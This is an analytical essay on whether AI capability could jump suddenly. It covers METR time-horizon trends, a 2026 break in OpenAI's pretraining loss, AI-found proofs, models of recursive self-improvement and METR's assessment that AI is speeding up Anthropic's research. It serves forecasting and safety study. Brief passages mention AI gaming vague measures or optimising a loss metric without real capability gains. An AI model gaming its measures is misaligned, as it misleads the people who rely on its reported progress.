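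Christiano's argument is weakest in assuming that a worse version is useful. An aircraft that generates 90% of the lift it needs stays on the ground, and a proof with a gap does not establish its theorem. The argument also does not establish how long the worse versions will last. If each generation of AI lasts six months, a company could release three inferior versions and still go from mediocre to superhuman in two years. Continuity in Christiano's sense therefore makes an overnight leap unlikely, but it is a much weaker objection to a take-off lasting a year or two.

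Large-scale reinforcement learning is the nearest thing to a missing component in recent AI. It is a second stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. From 2024, companies used it to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability. One new method can therefore add a lot to a system that is otherwise much the same, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

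However, the wider trend changed only in speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's best score on it began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with roughly straight lines before and after each break. The method's benefits were also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of its four measures. On the fourth, which used programming problems that models get five attempts at without outside tools, progress followed a single straight line. A component that unlocked general ability should have helped there too. This evidence so far favors Hanson and Christiano, although one change in training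 doubled the pace, which is more than Hanson's picture of many small contributions would suggest.

### The length of tasks AI can do

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of AI's progress on longer pieces of work. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then fits a curve for how an AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task AI can do, and AI usually finishes much faster than the person did.

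*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR repeated the analysis with more tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for both the original and the larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
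|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models before 2023, both columns use the original scores. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The acceleration appears in both sets of tasks, but its size depends on which tasks METR includes. The new set lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper.

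Some of the acceleration may also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, at under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, at 60 minutes. But progress didn't slow to its old pace afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every four months. That comparison rests on only two models, and the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes.

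The human times are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals.

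By AI Impacts' standard, this acceleration is not a discontinuity. Two years of doubling every 89 days puts AI about 2.4 years ahead of the 196-day trend, and the lead builds up gradually over many models. But a ten-year jump would be very large in a field that moves this fast. Ten years at the 196-day rate is nearly 19 doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person two centuries of full-time work. AI could automate most knowledge work without coming close to that. The historical base rate is therefore good evidence against a ten-year jump, but poor evidence against a sudden take-off.

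A modern version of Yudkowsky's argument is that the curve will bend further upward. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common view that AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to over several months, because the skills are the same. METR tested an upward-bending curve on models released up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better. Later data may not help much, because METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

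### The break in pretraining loss

A sharper break has appeared in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

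METR estimates that the multiple is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Nine months at those speeds would put OpenAI about two to seven years ahead of its old trend. This is a bigger departure than the one in task length, but it falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and OpenAI made the gain over several models.

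The old trend was also unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break in much the same way. If gw is right, much of the sudden improvement is catching up, and the rate should fall once the backlog is used up. Anthropic's loss gives this some support. It also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic had kept improving while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

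The data may have a simpler problem. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its text sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

Even a real break in the loss trend need not mean a break in what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In 2024 capability sped up while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss began falling faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which could raise benchmark scores without any change in loss. Someone looking at loss alone would have missed the 2024 acceleration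 and might now greatly overestimate the practical effect of the one in 2026.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

AI contributed to two major mathematical proofs within three months in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?* In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and guided the approach for much of the work.

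The overall rate of discovery had shown only modest signs of this. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes of pace in many fields, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. METR concluded that the discovery of mathematical results had accelerated "somewhat" and the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply, as quoted in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*. AI agents had collected the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

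Steady progress can produce a change this abrupt because a proof either works or doesn't. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and AI gets each one wrong 2% of the time. It will complete the whole proof in about 2% of attempts. If AI halves its error rate every six months, its success rate rises to 13%, then 37%, then 61%. Someone who counts only finished proofs would see AI go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within eighteen months, even though its error rate fell smoothly.

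Spending more can also bring the date forward. Because a computer can check each proof, a company can run many attempts and keep one that works. In the same example, a hundred independent attempts at a 2% success rate would have more than an 80% chance of producing a valid proof. The Navier–Stokes effort used 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of nonstop work by one agent, so its timing depended partly on when OpenAI chose to spend that much on a single problem.

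The best argument for a jump in underlying ability is the break in OpenAI's loss, which came about six months before the Navier–Stokes proof. gw guesses that the proof came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, and both are on the steep part of the curve. But a jump in general ability should also have appeared in the broad indices, and it did not. This isn't conclusive, because the indices may measure gains at the very top poorly. A better test would be to give each earlier model the same problem and budget and see whether they came gradually closer to solving it. For now, the more likely explanation is that AI was improving quickly but continuously, and that several famous problems were just beyond its abilities.

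Other kinds of knowledge work could change in the same way wherever nearly correct results are worth little and AI is close to producing fully correct ones. But few have anything like a proof checker. A company can't generate ten thousand market research reports and have a computer pick out the correct one, so AI would have to be reliable on almost every attempt before the company could stop checking its work.

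## Could AI that does its own research produce a jump?

AI that did its own research could make AI progress several times faster within months, even if the acceleration later faded. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". A feedback loop could begin well before AI is that capable, as soon as it does enough of the research to speed up its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work, although no AI can yet design and develop its successor unaided.

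Forecasters who expect a sudden take-off usually have in mind a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves the software faster. AI can also help design chips or earn money to buy more of them, but those chips have to be made in factories. New software can run on machines a company already owns, so the software loop could run much faster.

### The loop in one equation

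Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power for the same performance. Let R be research input, the amount of research work that goes into improving A. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which most recent papers on the subject adapt to AI, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much research progress speeds up as research input grows. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as much research input to progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 24% unless research input rises to compensate.

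Human research input grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI researchers run on computers, so a company whose AI becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same hardware. Research input (R) then rises in step with efficiency (A), and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

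Suppose λ − β is 0.1. Each doubling then takes about 93% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes only about 15 times as long as the first (1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … ≈ 15). If the first doubling takes four months, efficiency becomes infinite after about five years in this idealised model. Nobody expects that to happen, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. If λ − β is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and growth keeps slowing.

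These two cases look similar at first, since an explosion this weak would begin as a mild acceleration. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take 30 months in the accelerating case, 40 months at a constant pace, and 56 months in the slowing case.

The change of pace when AI takes over the research could matter more. If efficiency has been doubling every four months and automation then raises research input tenfold, a λ of 0.5 makes progress about 3.2 times as fast. Even if λ − β is −0.1, so that the loop slows from the first day, efficiency doubles about seven times in the next year instead of three. The pace returns to its old level only after efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. A take-off could therefore be sudden even if the loop could not sustain itself.

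Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio from history. If efficiency grew at a steady rate while research input grew, the extra research must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier estimates from several fields. Three appear below, with the effect each would have if λ were 0.5.

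| Field | λ/β (range) | λ − β if λ is 0.5 | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | −0.10 | 7% longer than the last |
| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.10 | 7% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.24 | 15% shorter |

The estimate for language models is the most relevant of the three, and the only one whose whole range is above 1. But a value above 1 is enough for a jump only if AIs doing research need nothing except hardware to run on.

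### Experiments need computing power too

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore divides research input into labour and computing power. Whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself then depends on how well a company can replace one with the other.

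A common middle assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which R equals compute^γ × labour^(1−γ). The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much compute matters. With compute fixed, AI labour now adds less to research, and the loop accelerates only if λ(1−γ) is larger than β. For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 pass the simpler test, but they pass this one only if γ is below 0.2. At γ = 0.3, λ(1−γ) is 0.35, so the loop slows down.

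Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that spends efficiently devotes a share γ of its research budget to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that also holds for research as a whole, γ is about two thirds, and λ would have to be more than three times β for the loop to sustain itself on software alone. None of the central estimates in the table is that high, which is a serious argument against such a loop, though the calculation is rough.

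If compute and labour are strict complements, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each. Once a company has enough AI researchers to use all its chips, adding more doesn't increase research input, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Most real inputs fall somewhere between these cases. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for strict complements, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and higher for inputs that replace each other easily. If labour and compute start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double research input. With an elasticity of 0.8, unlimited AI labour could raise research input 16-fold, and if λ is 0.5, progress would then be four times as fast. Both values rule out an endless acceleration, but a fourfold speed-up could still be enough for a sudden take-off.

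Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, so the way each company changed its mix of computing power and staff should indicate how easily one replaces the other. They got 2.58, which implies easy substitution. They then repeated the analysis, measuring computing power by the number of experiments a company could run on models close to the largest current size, and got approximately zero. The results conflict because computing power became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive.

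Neither figure deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio would have little effect, but they admit that if the ratio changed a lot over time, the near-zero figure could be badly wrong. The ratio is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

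The main reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. They choose more promising ideas and waste fewer runs on mistakes. If results from models a thousandth of the full size carried over reliably, a company could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. But human researchers already learn from small models, so AI would have to do this better than they do to ease the compute limit. Sceptics add that someone eventually has to test an idea at full size.

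Another problem is that many improvements only help in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If future improvements also need ever larger training runs, software can't advance far ahead of hardware. But today's largest runs are already very large, and nobody knows how many undiscovered improvements would work at their present size.

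### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to estimate how long take-off would last with such a loop. It calculates this time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the "effective FLOP gap", which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, but he thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible.

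The evidence is weak on the size of the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap resembles the one between chimpanzees and humans, a model about three times as large might be enough to close it, which under the usual scaling rules takes only about ten times as much compute to train. But AI is far better at some tasks than at others. Its speed and memory might let it do 20% of the work long before it could do the rest, which would make the gap large.

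Davidson built up the estimate of speed in stages:

| Version of the model | Length of take-off |
|---|---|
| 10,000-fold gap, effective compute growing about 3.2-fold a year, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Fuller treatment of investment and its bottlenecks, still no help from AI | 12 years |
| The same, with AI automating part of research and of the wider economy | 5 years |
| Median of simulations over the whole range of assumptions | About 3 years |

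Help from AI therefore cut the take-off from twelve years to five. The final drop to three years instead occurs because AI research might be easier to automate than other work, and because simulations in which AGI is easy to build can't include a very large gap. Many of the simulated take-offs that lasted under a year happened more simply, when a company crossed a small gap by using a much larger share of the world's chips for one training run.

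Effective compute has recently grown faster than the 3.2-fold a year Davidson assumed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in pretraining alone has been growing more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years even without a feedback loop. However, Davidson had good reason to assume slower growth, since spending on the largest training run can't outpace the supply of chips indefinitely.

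The model leaves out data and measures AI on a single scale, so enough effective compute eventually lets AI do everything. The single-scale assumption matters more than the exact size of the gap, because AI that does its own research could make AI much cheaper without making it able to do new things.

### Efficiency and capability

Jones's model treats researchers as interchangeable units. Tadepalli points out that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is implausible, and it is no more plausible for copies of a mediocre AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the loop in the equation above an "efficiency explosion", which produces more and more AI labour without making it more intelligent. Ord regards this as a lower bound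 on what might happen, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli divides AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. If capability lags, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research, and if efficiency lags, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

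The "weak links" objection is that the tasks that still need people would limit research, because a process with many necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest ones allow. Assuming research needs every task in fixed proportion, it would at most double if AI did half of the tasks instantly and people moved to the other half. At 90% automation, it could rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's main estimate assumes that more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, which raises the limits to about sixfold at 50% automation and 370-fold at 90%.

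The ceiling therefore rises steeply as automation approaches 100%, which is the best reply to the objection. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, where bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The disagreement is then about how fast AI will take over the last and hardest tasks, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year of work.

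Tadepalli estimates this speed from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. If research work is spread across task lengths in the same way as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This estimate is probably too high, because tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, and METR's tasks are mostly well-defined technical problems.

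Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, on a scale where anything above 1 is fast enough. The ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which rest on poor data. For example, published estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from 9% to more than threefold.

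The model also leaves out experiment compute, so the true conditions may be harder to meet than Tadepalli's. But they may also be easier to meet, because the model gives no special role to AI with better research judgement than any person and never reaches complete automation. If AI did take over every research task, no human weak links would remain.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, rather than modelling individual tasks. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. If a given proportional increase in research effort yields the same proportional increase in efficiency, the loop sustains itself only when those 6.5 points raise research effort 2.7-fold in turn, or by roughly 15% per point. They put the recent figure at about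 9%, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported after 16 points of progress. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a roughly tenfold gain, and they consider even the self-reported fourfold figure too high.

Even this comparison is a poor basis for predicting next year, because the benefit of each additional point has been increasing. More generally, Ord points out that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since the relationship could change just outside that range.

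The speed-up from AI doing its own research could also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model training until another part limits progress. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can at most become twice as fast. Progress would then stall until AI could also improve the other parts.

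An economic loop could keep a weak software loop going. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, experiments and data, and these improve AI further. Davidson and colleagues find that the two loops can produce explosive growth by reinforcing each other. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The economic loop relieves the shortage of compute, but its speed is limited by construction and investment, so it better explains a take-off over several years than one over several months.

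In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* conclude that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a reasonable reading of the models, most of which depend on numbers that only the AI companies have, such as the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI.

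### Retraining takes time

An improvement to the training process helps only once a company has trained a new model with it, which can take months. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and proves that growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI does the research that doubles computer speeds, and each doubling makes the AI twice as fast, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months. If that pattern continued, computer speed would become infinite after four years.

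If each generation of AI takes at least, say, three months to develop, only a limited number fit into any period and growth stays finite. Ord thinks some minimum is likely. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the time each generation takes, settle at a fast but constant exponential rate, and then flatten out as AI approaches some limit.

A minimum generation time is a good argument against infinite growth, but take-off could still be sudden. With four generations a year, each ten times as efficient as the last, AI would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in a year. Ord also notes that even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would produce a decade of progress each year. AI would then be ten years ahead of its old trend after about 13 months, which would be a clear discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. But if λ is 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires a hundredfold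 increase in research input, and a shortage of compute or a few weak links could prevent that increase.

Companies can make some improvements to an AI system without retraining the model, for example by rewriting the software through which it uses tools. Each round of improvement can take seconds, but Ord doubts that such improvements would go far while the model stayed the same.

### Tasks that are hard to check

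AI learns fastest when a computer can score its attempts, and research judgement is hard to score. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. Automating the work of improving AI's scores on those measures is of little use if people still have to decide what to measure.

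In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research has unusually good measures of progress. Companies can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that do well on one measure also tend to work elsewhere. For example, researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later proved useful for generating text and images.

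Patel is probably right that much of AI research is easier to check than most office work. But good measures can still mislead, as the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss may have done. An automated researcher that only tried to lower the loss could lower it greatly while adding much less to what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

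### Data that only deployment supplies

Many jobs depend on knowledge that people don't usually write down for outsiders, such as which risks a client will accept or why a company abandoned an earlier plan. Ord lists such contextual information among the things that could limit an explosion. AI companies might be able to collect it only by having AI do the work in real organisations, in which case they would get the data no faster than employers adopted AI.

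Patel's reply draws on a study with Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. However, the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. This work required no expertise in other fields, so an automated AI researcher could presumably do it too.

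This is good evidence that a shortage of data need not stop the software loop. It is weaker evidence about other jobs, because the study measured progress in predicting text, and better filtering of public documents can't provide information that companies never published.

A more promising answer is that people learn a new job from far fewer examples than AI needs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a method that lets AI learn from little data and keep learning while in use. AI could then pick up a company's unwritten knowledge as a new employee does. Patel has long argued that today's models are less useful at work because they lack this ability. If automated researchers found such a method early, the lack of deployment data would matter much less.

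### From AI research to law, finance and management

Even if AI takes over AI research and the loop accelerates, AI might not quickly become able to do most work in law, finance or management. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities to keep going, so AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and algorithm design but much more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

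Patel argues that automated AI research would improve AI even at jobs that no researcher was working on. GPT-6 is still narrow in a sense, because it can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Yet it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.

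History partly supports Patel, because AI has improved at many kinds of work at once. But companies were also collecting new training data and human feedback throughout that time. Automated research would speed up the discovery of methods much more than the supply of expert feedback. If past progress required both, a year of automated research would not produce the same broad improvement as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

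The inference is also stronger for some occupations than for others. In bookkeeping and much of financial analysis, a computer can check whether the totals agree with the records, so AI can practise much as it does in programming. Drafting legal contracts is harder because, although AI has plenty of examples to learn from, a badly written clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Management is harder still, because a company can't repeat a decision under the same conditions, and the result depends on what competitors and staff do. AI could practise in simulated companies, but what it learned would be only as accurate as the simulation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that science will accelerate most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

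Efficiency gains would spread more easily than capability gains. If AI needed a hundredth of the computing power to run, the same chips could support a hundred times as many copies, whether they were writing code or processing insurance claims. A large, sudden efficiency gain could remove any shortage of computing power for the tasks AI already does well. It would help much less with tasks AI can't yet do reliably, which most occupations include.

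A forecast that relies on AI speeding up its own research should therefore include a separate probability that the gains spread to other knowledge work. As an invented example, a forecaster might see a 40% chance that automated research makes AI progress several times faster within a few years, and a 50% chance that, if it does, AI will soon be able to do nearly all knowledge work. The chance of a take-off by this route would then be 20%. Assuming that faster AI progress is certain to automate knowledge work would raise the 50% to 100% and double the estimate to 40%.

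## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, whose models now seem to improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. This estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

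In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR never asked to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

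### How METR arrived at a factor of two

The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, so the last year brought almost two years of progress at the old rate. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a lead of about eleven months over the old trend. That is far less than a ten-year discontinuity, but the lead would keep growing even if the pace stayed the same.

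The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models. To put many benchmarks on one scale, METR also has to assume how the difficulty of their tasks is distributed. A model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks has made a lot of progress if those tasks lie far up the scale, but little if they lie close together. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

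When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The ratio also depends on the earlier period, when Anthropic's progress was relatively slow. In an invented example, scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If bad luck slowed early progress and the underlying pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5.

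A single large improvement can look like a faster trend, too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of compute for it, in which case progress could slow again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support a case for one jump followed by progress at the old rate. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, dated by when most employees could use them. Including the recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump much less plausible. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

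The overall figure of about two is a judgement based partly on unpublished evidence. Most of the team, though not all, agreed with it, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take nearly eight years at 1.3 times the speed, but only a little over three years at 3 times.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

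Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw "signs of life". So far the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people with their research, which is an early and partial form of the software feedback loop.

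In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and a company has a strong incentive to give them more of it when they suddenly have many more ideas to test. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain, counted in doublings, and compute supplies 45%. As a rough illustration, taking 55% of METR's 80% would put AI's share at 44%.

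The distinction between AI and compute matters a lot for a forecast, because the next speed-up would need more chips as well as better AI. AI could still be the ultimate cause of the earlier speed-up if it gave Anthropic the reason to add compute.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson. He assumes that labour growth accelerated and compute growth did not. Since progress doubled anyway, he concludes that a shortage of compute can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe. That conclusion loses much of its support if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute. Davidson also accepts that the bottleneck may only appear later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the argument.

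### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore see how the benchmark trend produces a figure of 1.9, but they have to trust METR on most of the rest, including the 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which is the most important gap for anyone forecasting a take-off. Outsiders can't tell whether METR considered a shortage of experiment compute and dismissed it for good reasons, or had too little data to judge.

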